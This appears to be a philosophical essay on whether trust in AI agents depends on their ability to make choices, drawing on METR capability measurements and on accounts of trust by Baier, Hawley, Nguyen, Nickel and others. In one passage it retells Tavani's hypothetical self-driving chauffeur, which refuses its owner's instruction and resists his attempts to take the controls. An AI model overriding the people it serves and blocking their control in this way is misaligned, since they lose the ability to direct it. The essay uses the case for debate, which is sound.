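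An agent built on a language model can give reasons for its choices, but those reasons don't show what caused them. Asked why it booked the train, it may answer that the bus was often late and that the family had called the bride their favourite niece. It could probably defend taking the bus equally well. People also make up reasons afterwards. If they differ from such agents, it is because someone who defends a choice is normally committed to the defence, so if it fails she has to give up either the defence or the choice. Some AI agents also change course when a user points out a mistake. It is hard to tell by watching them whether they do so from a standpoint of their own, and Braun and Albrecht themselves say that the behaviour is often indistinguishable.

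Their objection weakens premise 3 less than one might expect, because Braun and Albrecht still count pseudo-agents as a source of "agential risk", the risk of depending on something that acts autonomously. The family faces two risks, that the train will be late and that the agent will misjudge how much they care about a delay. The second exists whether or not the agent has a standpoint, because the family left the matter open and the agent settled it by booking. They could remove this risk by specifying everything in advance, but then they would be doing most of the work they wanted the agent to do.

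If "decides" means only that the system's own processing settles a question the user left open, premise 3 is true of the wedding agent on all three views. A stronger meaning requires the system to settle the question for reasons it accepts as its own. On the belief-desire view, the premise is then true of no current system, and Dennett would say that this requirement adds nothing. A defender of the choice condition can therefore safely use only the weaker meaning.

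### What agents can do now

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human times, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

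The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

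In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report, gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). The interval is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until it had harder tasks.

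On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand and already behind the latest models, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra three days before METR's update (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*).

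The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

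Agents also do much worse in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about 4 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, uses figures that AI companies have released about their own staff's use of agents. It puts the task length at the same success rate at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task and may take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the project, but this can't explain all of it, because Naam's gaps are more than thirtyfold.

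According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of models, but in only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run models for users.

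The time horizon is weak evidence about the kind of deciding that premise 3 needs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The agent has to find its own means, often over many steps, but like the wedding agent that was told V, it knows what counts as success. METR's November update also included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

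Zvi Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that the model solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but such a system would have no trouble with the fares and the probabilities and might still put V in the wrong place.

A system can meet the choice condition even if its judgement is poor. An agent that books the flight to a distant cousin's wedding has used its discretion, though badly. Longer tasks tend to leave more to the agent, because a user who describes a week's work in three sentences leaves most of the trade-offs unstated.

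## Accounts of trust that do not ask for motives

An agent that decides how much a family's punctuality matters has discretion, but whether anyone can trust it depends on what trust is. Many philosophers hold that a trustee must have goodwill or commitment. Others require no particular motives, so their accounts could apply to machines. *Medical AI* (2024), a reply to a critic of trust in medical machines, points out that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy.

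On a given account of trust, it is apt to speak of trusting a machine if someone could have the relation to it that the account describes. Two good test cases are an ordinary thermostat and the office manager's agent, which has a company card and a two-day meeting to arrange. If the thermostat qualifies, the "only when" claim is false on that account. If the agent qualifies, the "whenever" claim has passed a test. But if both qualify, the agent's ability to choose is probably not why it qualifies.

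### Trust as a good bet

Rational accounts treat trust as a judgement of probability. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust as how likely a person thinks it is that another agent, or a group of agents, will perform a particular action. Another sociologist, James Coleman, gave a rule for acting on such an estimate in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). One should place trust if

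p × G > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability that the trustee will do what it is trusted to do, G is what the trustor gains if it does, and L is what she loses if it does not, both compared with not trusting. Solving for p gives an equivalent rule, that the trustor should place trust if p is greater than L / (G + L).

Suppose a translator has a text due at five o'clock. She can finish it at home, or on the train to see her sister if her laptop battery lasts. The visit is worth 60 euros to her, but if the battery dies, she will end up 240 euros worse off than if she had stayed at home. She should therefore go if p, the probability that the battery lasts, is above 240 / (240 + 60) = 0.8. While the battery is new, she estimates p at 0.9. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 60 = 54 euros and her expected loss is 0.1 × 240 = 24 euros, so she goes. Two years later she estimates p at 0.7. Her expected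 gain is then 42 euros and her expected loss is 72 euros, so she stays at home.

Suppose instead that she asks a colleague to finish the text while she visits her sister. If the gain and the loss are the same, and she thinks he is 90% likely to do it, the sums are again 54 against 24. By Coleman's rule, she trusts the battery in the same sense as she trusts the colleague. She may think about the colleague's motives, but only as evidence about p, much as she thinks about the battery's age. Unlike the battery, the colleague may try harder if he knows how much a delay would hurt her. But p already includes any such effect, so the rule doesn't distinguish the two cases.

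A thermostat can be trusted in this sense just as easily. A family going away for a week in January could pay a neighbour 40 euros to check on the house, or rely on the thermostat and risk 2,000 euros of damage from a burst pipe. They should rely on the thermostat if they think it is more than about 98% likely to work.

The office manager can apply the same calculation to her agent. If booking the meeting herself would take time worth 120 euros, and a bad booking would cost 600, she should use the agent if p is above 600 / 720, or about 0.83. However, p is harder to estimate here, because the family knows what the thermostat has to do, while the manager has to estimate how likely it is that whatever the agent chooses will suit her. A booking can also be neither a clear success nor a clear failure, such as a cheap hotel an hour from the station. With more than two outcomes, she needs the full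 expected-value formula, of which Coleman's rule is the simplest case.

If rational accounts are right, premise 1 is false, because a trustor need not leave anything for the trustee to settle. Choice is then not necessary for trust, and it is sufficient only in the empty sense that every system has some probability of success, whether or not it chooses. Gambetta's definition does mention agents, which strictly speaking excludes the battery. If only things that make decisions are agents, his definition also requires choice, but nothing in the idea of a probability explains that restriction. Critics such as Mark Ryan would add that trust of this calculating kind is only reliance.

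### Relying without checking

Ferrario and colleagues describe a simple trust in which the trustor does not watch the trustee closely, as someone who has done Coleman's calculation still might. X *simply trusts* Y when X is willing to rely on Y to achieve a goal and plans to do so without "control", that is, without gathering or processing any further information about whether Y is capable. X need not believe anything about Y, so even small children can simply trust their parents.

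The other two forms of trust involve a belief that Y is trustworthy, meaning that Y has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without control. X *reflectively trusts* Y if X holds this belief, even if it is false, and the strength of this trust is X's confidence in the belief. If X is also willing to rely on Y without control, X has *paradigmatic trust*, which Ferrario and colleagues think is what most people mean by "trust".

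People can have different forms of trust in something as simple as a thermostat. A householder who has read the test reports and no longer checks the radiators has paradigmatic trust in it. Her lodger, who has never thought about the thermostat, has simple trust without the belief. Her husband agrees that the reports are excellent but still gets up at night to check, so he has the belief without the willingness. Ferrario and colleagues call the last two forms deviant. One of their examples is two colleagues from countries that have been at war, each of whom has good grounds for thinking the other trustworthy but still cannot stop checking.

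A person can also trust one system in different ways for different goals. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a data scientist called Diana who helps build a prediction system for a company. She understands how it works, so she can have paradigmatic trust in its predictions. But she does not know the business, so she may have only simple trust that the system will benefit the company, partly because her job requires her to get on with the work.

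Ferrario and colleagues add in a footnote that judging trustworthiness should take in the cost of control as well as the probability, the benefit and the harm. Suppose the office manager can check each booking for 30 euros' worth of her time, and that she always catches a bad one and books the hotel herself instead. If p is 0.9, relying on the agent unchecked is worth 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 600 = 48 euros to her, while relying on it and checking is worth 0.9 × 120 − 30 = 78. By Coleman's rule she should place trust, since 48 is positive, but she does better to rely on the agent without simply trusting it. The expected loss from bad bookings falls below the 30 euros that checking costs only when p is above 0.95.

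Relying on a system without checking it saves the manager more work when the system has discretion. She can check a thermostat at a glance, but to check an agent's choice of hotel she has to look at the hotels it passed over, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid. This difference may be why trust seems more pressing once machines choose, but it gives no reason to think that simple trust in a thermostat is impossible. Premise 1 is therefore false on this account too, and the ability to choose is again not necessary for trust and only trivially sufficient.

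The ability to learn might even count against a machine. Ferrario and colleagues note that developers often retrain AI systems on new data, so the same customer may get a different answer next month. The manager's ten good bookings are therefore evidence about the version that made them, and not necessarily about a retrained one. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that no program that learns can be as trustworthy as one that does not, unless someone keeps the learning sufficiently under control.

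In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) later tied the idea more closely to monitoring. They used an account called "trust as anti-monitoring" to relate the justification of an AI system's trustworthiness to the need to monitor the system in use.

### The unquestioning attitude

Karen Jones holds that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). She counts firms and government bodies as agents, but thinks we can only rely on machinery. Several philosophers now reject this restriction. Jonathan Tallant argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, as when they trust a ladder to hold their weight. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic form of trust that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs and extends to objects and surroundings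 as well as people.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the fullest defence of the idea. To trust X to do P, in his sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. This involves being disposed to accept straight away that X will do it, and to turn aside questions about whether to accept it. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome them. Someone can also raise general doubts and still trust. A psychologist who studies how unreliable memory is, but never wonders whether she really had toast for breakfast, still trusts her memory.

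Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall relies on her rope to save her life and may know that modern ropes practically never break, but she does not yet trust it, because she keeps worrying about it. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. They mainly learn to stop thinking about the rope, rather than anything new about it, which is how an experienced climber can give all her attention to the climb.

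If Nguyen is right, we can trust a rope, which has nothing to decide, so the "only when" claim is false, and so is premise 1. A household also trusts its thermostat in this way once it stops wondering about it, and the manager trusts her agent in this way if she forwards its confirmations to her staff without opening them. The agent's ability to choose may even make this kind of trust harder. Nguyen suggests that we don't come to trust the weather or the flowers in a garden in this way because they so clearly have something like a will of their own, whereas the ground is mute and simple. An agent that keeps making unexpected bookings may prompt the very questions that this kind of trust excludes. But Nguyen thinks many people already take the unquestioning attitude towards Google Search, which makes many choices about what they see.

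A natural objection is that this account does not distinguish betrayal from breakage. A climbing partner who lets go of the rope to answer his phone has betrayed the climber, whereas a rope that snaps has only broken. Durán and Pozzi accept that we trust a car in a figurative sense, but not that we could fittingly demand an apology from it.

Nguyen answers by looking at when people feel betrayed. He relies on a shelf to hold his books, and if it collapses he is deeply annoyed but doesn't feel betrayed. He reacts much more sharply if his car's steering fails or his phone starts to scroll at random. People also speak of betrayal when their memory goes or their hands begin to shake, even though they don't think a promise was broken. Nguyen argues that we use the unquestioning attitude to make things part of how we think and act. When one of them fails, the sense of betrayal is a kind of alienation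 from something we had treated as part of ourselves.

He also argues against the view that betrayal is about broken commitments. A university's payroll staff have commitments to the people they pay, but someone whose salary arrives late is more likely to be furious than to feel betrayed. Betrayal seems to need closeness, and integration explains closeness better than commitment does.

His answer preserves a difference between the steering and the shelf, but both are objects that simply break. The climber can still ask her partner how he could do such a thing, but it makes no sense to ask the rope. Nguyen accepts this. He says he is not trying to show that objects are open to moral criticism, and he offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the forms that people direct at agents. For those who think trust always brings the possibility of moral betrayal, his account leaves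 out the trust they were asking about. For those who allow more than one form of trust, the rope is a good counterexample to the choice condition as a claim about trust in general.

### E-trust and delegation

Work on trust between computer programs looks more favourable to the choice condition, because many of the agents it discusses make choices. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo writes about "e-trust", which is trust in digital settings or involving artificial agents. Ferrario and colleagues report that her account of trust among artificial agents assumes an ideal rational agent, "able to choose the best option for itself" given a situation and a goal. This is very close to the expert group's wording about deciding the best action.

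On Taddeo's account, the trustor selects a trustee by its trustworthiness, a value the trustor computes from the trustee's past performance. E-trust is a second-order property, meaning a property of another relation between the two. Suppose a purchasing program has to order paper. One supplier's program has delivered on time in 96 cases out of 100, and another's in 81. The purchasing program orders from the first and does not track the delivery. Buying is the first-order relation, and e-trust is how the program buys, choosing the supplier by its record and then leaving it unsupervised.

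In this example the purchasing program is the trustor, and it has to choose the best option. The supplier's program needs only a good record, which it could have earned by following a fixed timetable. In a network of such programs each may play both parts, so the assumption describes them all, but only the trustor's part requires choosing, whereas the choice condition is about the trustee.

Taddeo requires the trustee to be an artificial agent in the sense of Floridi and Sanders. An ordinary thermostat never changes its rule, so it isn't adaptable and falls outside e-trust. A spam filter that learns can qualify, even though it has no complex goal. Whether the manager's agent qualifies depends on the observer's level of abstraction. E-trust therefore doesn't firmly support either reading of the choice condition.

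Taddeo also describes trustworthiness as a guarantee that the trustee will act as expected without supervision. Ferrario and colleagues find this implausible for most cases of trust. They say a trustor usually has no guarantee and just thinks the trustee is reliable enough to be worth relying on.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf give a simpler definition of trust. As Ferrario and colleagues report it, A trusts B when A decides to delegate to B something that matters to A in achieving a goal. Either party can be a human or an artificial agent, and the two can deal with each other face to face or at a distance, which gives eight kinds of trust. Here again, the decision in the definition is the trustor's.

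A householder who leaves her heating to a thermostat seems to fit this definition. Ferrario and colleagues add that the definition is meant for artificial agents that can make decisions. An artificial trustor clearly needs that ability to decide to delegate. If the trustee needs it too, the thermostat is excluded and something like the "only when" claim is true, but only in the weak form that includes a chess engine, whose goal is simply to win.

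A recent case of delegation shows why the strict form is hard to defend. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes giving an AI model a template for recording decisions and permission to pursue a software project's goal by any means the method allowed. In one sitting, the model produced a database schema, tools for checking the work and six records of decisions. Each record included an open question for Lumbroso, which he answered from his phone. He reports that he delegated the implementation entirely and kept oversight of the trade-offs, though he has no comparison case.

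This was delegation of something important by any ordinary standard, so it was trust under Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's definition. The model had great freedom over the means, but it asked when parts of the goal conflicted. If the choice condition requires a system to settle such conflicts itself, the model did not meet it, and the definition then makes choice in the strict sense unnecessary for trust. As for whether choice is sufficient, the manager's agent counts as trusted once she decides to hand it the meeting, but so does anything else to which one can delegate.

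### Discretionary authority

Unlike these accounts, the one Nickel (2022) proposes in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* makes premise 1 true by definition. On his view, someone trusts an AI application if her expectations of it make her willing to let it settle questions that matter in practice. He calls this giving it discretionary authority. He has in mind a doctor who used to judge from a few measurements and her own observations whether a frail patient should have some treatment. She now decides largely by a colour-coded risk score, which a program calculates from the patient's records.

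The doctor predicts that the program will do well, and she also thinks that it ought to, given its purpose. Nickel calls the second a normative expectation. She can still hold it when the program keeps missing high-risk patients, because the program is then failing at the job the hospital bought it to do. To trust the program, she must both have these expectations and give it authority. She does not trust it if she gives it authority only because she has no other good option, or if she thinks well of it but gives it no authority because she has no use for it.

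Nickel takes the meaning of discretion from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A question calls for discretion when no principles we could formulate beforehand determine the answer, even if we can list the factors to weigh. A thermostat has no discretion by this test, because the householder has set it to heat below 19 degrees and that setting determines whether the boiler should run. Nickel's account therefore agrees with premise 2 as well as premise 1, and it excludes the thermostat for the same reason as the choice condition does.

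A risk score differs from the householder's heating setting even when the score comes from a fixed formula that someone wrote down beforehand. Her setting makes it correct for the heating to come on at 18 degrees, because she decides how warm her house should be. Writing down a formula for risk does not make its answers correct, since the patient may do well or badly whatever the formula gives. A doctor who accepts the score has therefore let the program answer a question that was open.

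This reply protects premise 2 but makes the "only when" claim harder to defend. A program that estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital within 30 days pursues no complex goal and chooses no action, but Nickel still allows the doctor to trust it. He argues that by presenting something as true, the program becomes subject to standards much like those for human assertions, and these give her a basis for letting it answer factual questions. His account thus supports the weaker condition that talk of trust is apt only when the system settles some question the user has left open, but not the stronger condition about the best action for a complex goal.

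The "whenever" claim does better. The manager gives her agent authority over which hotel to book, expects it to choose well, and thinks it ought to, since booking travel is what it is for. She can therefore trust it in Nickel's sense, and its discretion is part of the reason, unlike on the rational accounts. But this trust also depends on the normative expectation, which comes from the system's function in its setting, and some agents have no definite function. If the manager uses a general-purpose assistant that nobody offered for booking travel, it is less clear that the assistant ought to book well, in any sense beyond her wishing that it would. So Nickel's account alone does not quite support both readings. It supports both for systems with a recognised job, if one also drops the complex goal and asks only that they settle an open question.

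Nickel distinguishes the aptness of trust from its soundness. To judge whether a doctor's trust is sound, he asks which question she gives the program authority over, whether there are good reasons to do so, whether she has access to those reasons, and whether the authority has proper limits. Accuracy need not be the only reason, since a hospital may also want its doctors to decide similar cases alike. Trust can be unsound even if the program predicts well, for example if managers also use it to compare doctors' performance without their knowledge.

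Nickel's account also differs from simple trust over who is to blame when things go wrong. He argues that a doctor who merely stops checking the program takes no normative attitude towards it, so if her trust proves unwise, she can blame only herself. If she gives it authority because its makers offered it as fit for the purpose, she has a complaint against the people who built and deployed it, since they are obliged to make sure that it does its job. Nickel calls the program the object of this moral obligation, but not its bearer.

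## The objection that trust needs goodwill, commitment or responsibility

On Nickel's account, a user can trust a program even though only the people behind it owe her anything. Many philosophers think the trustee itself must also care about the trustor, have a commitment to her, or be answerable if it fails. If they are right, a machine could make many of its own decisions and people still could not aptly speak of trusting it.

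### Five views of what trust adds to reliance

Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. She contrasts it with reliance on someone's habits, on their fear or anger, or on motives that have nothing to do with the trustor. A comedian depends on his audience's reactions and a blackmailer on his victim's, but neither is trusting anyone. As a first approximation, she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The goodwill can be slight, as in her examples of asking strangers for directions in a foreign city and laying down one's arms in front of an enemy.

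An agent can decide which action is best without having goodwill. A swindler planning a fraud weighs his aims against each other and chooses his own means. The agent that booked the family's train had to estimate how much punctuality mattered to them, which is a kind of attention to their interests, but a skilled swindler also studies what his victims want.

Karen Jones holds that to trust someone is to be optimistic about her goodwill and competence, and also to expect that she will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones restricts trust to agents because only things with wills can have goodwill. This reasoning excludes machines only if they have no will.

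Suppose the family tells its agent that the bride's father is travelling and that everyone is counting on the agent, and it switches from the train to the flight. The message changed the agent's choice in the family's favour, which is roughly the pattern Jones describes. But setting a higher value for punctuality would have had the same effect. Anyone who thinks the agent meets her condition must hold that responding to people's dependence in the right way is enough, whether or not the agent cares about them.

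Richard Holton focuses instead on the trustor's attitude, arguing that to trust someone is to rely on them and be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. Simpson (2023), in *Trust: A Philosophical Study*, retells Holton's example of a shopkeeper who puts a man convicted of petty theft on the till. She is not sure that he won't steal, but she wants to give him a way back into society. She may well feel betrayed if he steals, whereas if the till miscounts, she will just call a repairer.

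Taken literally, Holton's view puts no condition on the trustee, so anyone who is ready to feel betrayed by her thermostat trusts it. To avoid this conclusion, we have to ask when feeling betrayed is fitting. A machine's ability to choose makes it fitting to criticise its choices, such as its choice of a hotel or a chess move, but that ability alone doesn't make it fitting to feel betrayed by them.

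Russell Hardin's account comes closest to describing what the wedding agent does. On his "encapsulated interest" view, the trustor believes that the trustee takes her interests into account because they are hers. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes Hardin as saying that he would not, in the usual sense, "trust a fully programmed automaton", even if it were programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Such a machine could easily meet the choice condition, so Hardin in effect rejects the "whenever" claim.

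Hardin's main concern was why the trustee serves the trustor. The manager's agent serves whoever is signed in, so if her deputy takes over the account after lunch, it will serve him instead. Today's systems are arguably not "fully programmed", since nobody wrote down how a neural network should balance punctuality against cost, but learning from examples does not obviously give the agent a reason to serve the manager in particular.

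Katherine Hawley rejects all of these conditions on motives. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. She imagines a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch because he is bad at judging quantities, so that she can eat his leftovers. She relies on him for lunch but does not trust him to bring it. But if they enjoy eating together, and he tells her what he will bring the next day and she says she is looking forward to it, he may have taken on a commitment. She could then reasonably expect an apology if he brought nothing.

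Hawley also argues that an account of trust should explain distrust. In her example, an honourable opponent wants to see her in prison for crimes he imagines she has committed. He bears her ill will and she cannot rely on him for help, but she need not distrust him if he is completely open and honest about it. On her view, to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it.

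Choosing one's own actions does not create commitments or goodwill. The colleague who misjudges his portions decides every morning how much food to pack, but that does not commit him to giving anyone lunch. People can also commit to things that leave them little to decide, such as arriving at nine.

### An employer and a burglar

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) discusses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. If the women know this, they may consider him reliable but not trustworthy, and he could disappoint but not betray them.

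Suppose the employer also draws up the rota, and must balance the business's needs against his staff's requests for days off. The women leave this to his judgement, and he does it fairly because he is afraid of a tribunal. He has discretion and a complex goal, yet on Baier's view the women rely on him without trusting him. He is therefore a counterexample to the principle behind the "whenever" claim, that leaving someone room to choose is enough to turn reliance into trust. He does not directly refute the claim itself, because it is about AI systems.

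This argument assumes that motive is decisive. Contract and law commit the employer to treating his staff fairly, and on Hawley's account his reasons for doing so don't matter. The account therefore seems to imply that women who rely on him to meet his commitments trust him to do so. Some readers will take this as an objection to Hawley. Others will say that the women trust him to follow the law but don't trust him as a person. If Hawley's account is right, a machine's lack of goodwill is not enough to rule out trust, which depends instead on whether the machine can have commitments.

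Hatherley compares a thief, Stan, with a patient, Brendan. For a month, Stan has watched a wealthy homeowner, Jane, leave at nine every Monday and return at seven. He plans to burgle her house next Monday and is relying on her to keep to her routine. Brendan has a chronic illness, and his family doctor, Dr Smith, has supported him for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can help.

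Coleman's rule treats these cases alike, since Stan can also weigh what he stands to gain against the chance that Jane will be at home. The other accounts distinguish them because Jane bears Stan no goodwill, has made no commitment to him, and would give him no right to feel betrayed if she stayed at home with a cold. Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties learning of it. Stan's reliance also fails this test, because Jane would call the police if she knew about it.

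Reliance on AI usually passes Baier's test. The manager can tell her agent that she is relying on it without undermining that reliance. But reliance on a bridge would also pass, so passing the test does little to show that reliance is trust.

Jane can choose what to do, just as Dr Smith can, but Stan leaves no decision to her. He is counting on her habits, and his plan could fail if she decided to spend her Monday differently. But Brendan relies on Dr Smith to decide what to do about his pain. The contrast fits the idea that trust requires leaving something for the trustee to decide. However, Brendan and Dr Smith also have a relationship that Stan and Jane lack, so the contrast cannot show that discretion makes the difference.

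### The category-mistake objection

Critics use these accounts to argue that talk of trustworthy machines is a category mistake:

1. Only something with motives or obligations can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.
2. AI systems have neither motives nor obligations.
3. So AI systems can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 refers to motives *or* obligations, so a defender of trust in AI could reject premise 2 by showing that some machine has either one. Critics therefore usually go through the main accounts of trust and argue that machines don't meet the requirements of any of them.

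Ryan lists five components of trust. The trustor has confidence in the trustee, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and thinks it will act from a certain kind of motive. Ryan thinks AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two. That is enough for what he calls the rational account, which requires only the first three, but he concludes that this account describes reliance rather than trust. One of his reasons is that, under it, the women could trust the sexist employer based on his record.

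Ryan also borrows an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. We expect competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but we don't expect them all to trust him. People can trust someone with a mediocre record, as they may when they make peace with those who have broken their word. This is a good reason not to equate trust with prediction, but it doesn't show that trust depends on the motives of whoever is trusted. Nguyen's unquestioning attitude is not a prediction either, and one can have it towards a rope, which has no motives.

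Ryan attributes what he calls the affective account of trust to Baier and Jones. He accepts that programmers may give AI motivational states, but he argues that it cannot consciously feel anything and that its decisions therefore don't matter to it. In his view, AI can do what the user trusts it to do, but the user's trust doesn't motivate it.

On the normative account, the trustor expects the trustee to do what it ought to do. The trustee must understand this expectation, be free to go against it, and be an appropriate subject of blame. To show why this freedom matters, Ryan imagines a friend who asks him to keep a secret. The secret turns out to be that the friend has kidnapped a politician and is holding him in his basement. Going to the police would break the friend's trust, but it would be the right thing to do.

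Ryan thinks we should blame people, not machines, for the harm AI does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that when machines learn and act on their own, nobody may have enough control over them to be fairly held responsible. Ryan replies that companies are responsible for the products they sell, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made the decision. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy would help companies avoid responsibility, which is a reason to be careful with the word even for someone who rejects the rest of his argument.

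Herman Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. When his wife has to get to hospital quickly, he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists his attempts to take the controls. Tavani feels let down. He thinks trust can extend to artificial agents, but he says it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its software prevented it from freely doing anything else.

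That reason could also excuse human traitors if human choices have causes that people do not control. Many philosophers think that we can blame people even so, and they need a different explanation of why we should not blame Johnny. The most promising one is that a person who refuses can usually consider whether the refusal was right, and can take the blame if it was not. A chauffeur that could also do this would be harder to excuse.

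Hatherley makes a similar case about medicine. He argues that AI systems have no motivation, so they can have neither goodwill nor the encapsulated interests that Hardin describes. They cannot bear obligations either. If a system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. On his view, saying that we trust an AI is like saying that we trust the sun to rise in the east.

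Hatherley thinks this matters little as long as doctors use AI as they use a stethoscope, because patients still trust the doctor's judgement. But if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will be obliged to follow it. Patients would then depend on decisions made by a system they cannot trust, rather than by their doctors. If Dr Smith only passed on the program's conclusion, Brendan might get better treatment but no longer have her judgement to trust, which was part of why he went to her.

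If the category-mistake objection is sound, talk of trust is never apt for an AI system. The "whenever" claim is then false, provided that at least one system decides the best action for a complex goal, as the manager's agent seems to. The "only when" claim is still true, but only because no system could be a counterexample to it. Any other "only when" claim would be true for the same reason, such as the claim that talk of trust is apt only when the system weighs less than a tonne.

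The "only when" claim is more interesting if it also covers possible future machines. Hatherley holds that only beings with agency can take part in relations of trust. On this view, a future machine that people could trust would have to be an agent, and presumably it would make choices. So the objection supports the idea that a trustee must be able to choose, but it also implies that this ability is not enough. It gives no reason to require a complex goal, since someone may be trusted simply to keep a secret.

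### Whether trust requires a motive

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the part of premise 1 that concerns motives. They argue that accounts based on goodwill or good character are too closely modelled on human beings. It makes sense to ask whether a manufacturing robot or a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even if the machine lacks the psychology needed for goodwill. They also quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we are often content to trust someone "without knowing much about the psychology of the one-trusted".

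The objectors can answer that not knowing about someone's psychology is different from knowing that they have none. Baier mentions people who fall asleep on a train, trusting the strangers around them not to take advantage. They know almost nothing about these strangers, but they would probably stay awake if they learned that the man opposite was incapable of caring whether anyone got hurt. Learning the same thing about a factory robot would change nothing, because nobody had supposed that it cared. The example does not settle the matter, because the objectors will say that people only ever relied on the robot, while Simion and Kelp will say that trust never required caring.

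Animals create a different difficulty for Ryan. He lists three cases of disappointment without betrayal: a computer that won't turn on, a lift that is out of order and a dog that has torn up the couch. Unlike the other two, the dog has feelings and may well be fond of its owner. If it can't betray her, affection is not enough for the kind of trust Ryan has in mind, and his case must rest mainly on responsibility. Feelings alone would then not qualify a machine for that kind of trust. But many owners would say that they trust their dog with the children, and if they are right, trust does not require responsibility either.

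Others accept premise 1 for only one kind of trust. Paul Faulkner distinguishes affective trust, which someone can betray, from predictive trust, which combines reliance with the belief that the trustee will do what is needed. He counts predictive trust as real trust, although a failure warrants only disappointment. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on how AI affects doctors' judgement, similarly concedes to Hatherley that an algorithm has no commitments, but keeps the thinner notion of trust that Ferrario and colleagues defend, which is relying without close monitoring.

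Experts can agree on a definition of trust in AI and still leave open whether trust needs goodwill, commitment or responsibility. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel agreed on a minimal definition of trust in AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific healthcare task. The panel also agreed that trust makes the trustor vulnerable to betrayal. A hospital can give a program discretionary power, but if Hatherley is right, the program cannot betray anyone, so the betrayal would have to come from somebody else.

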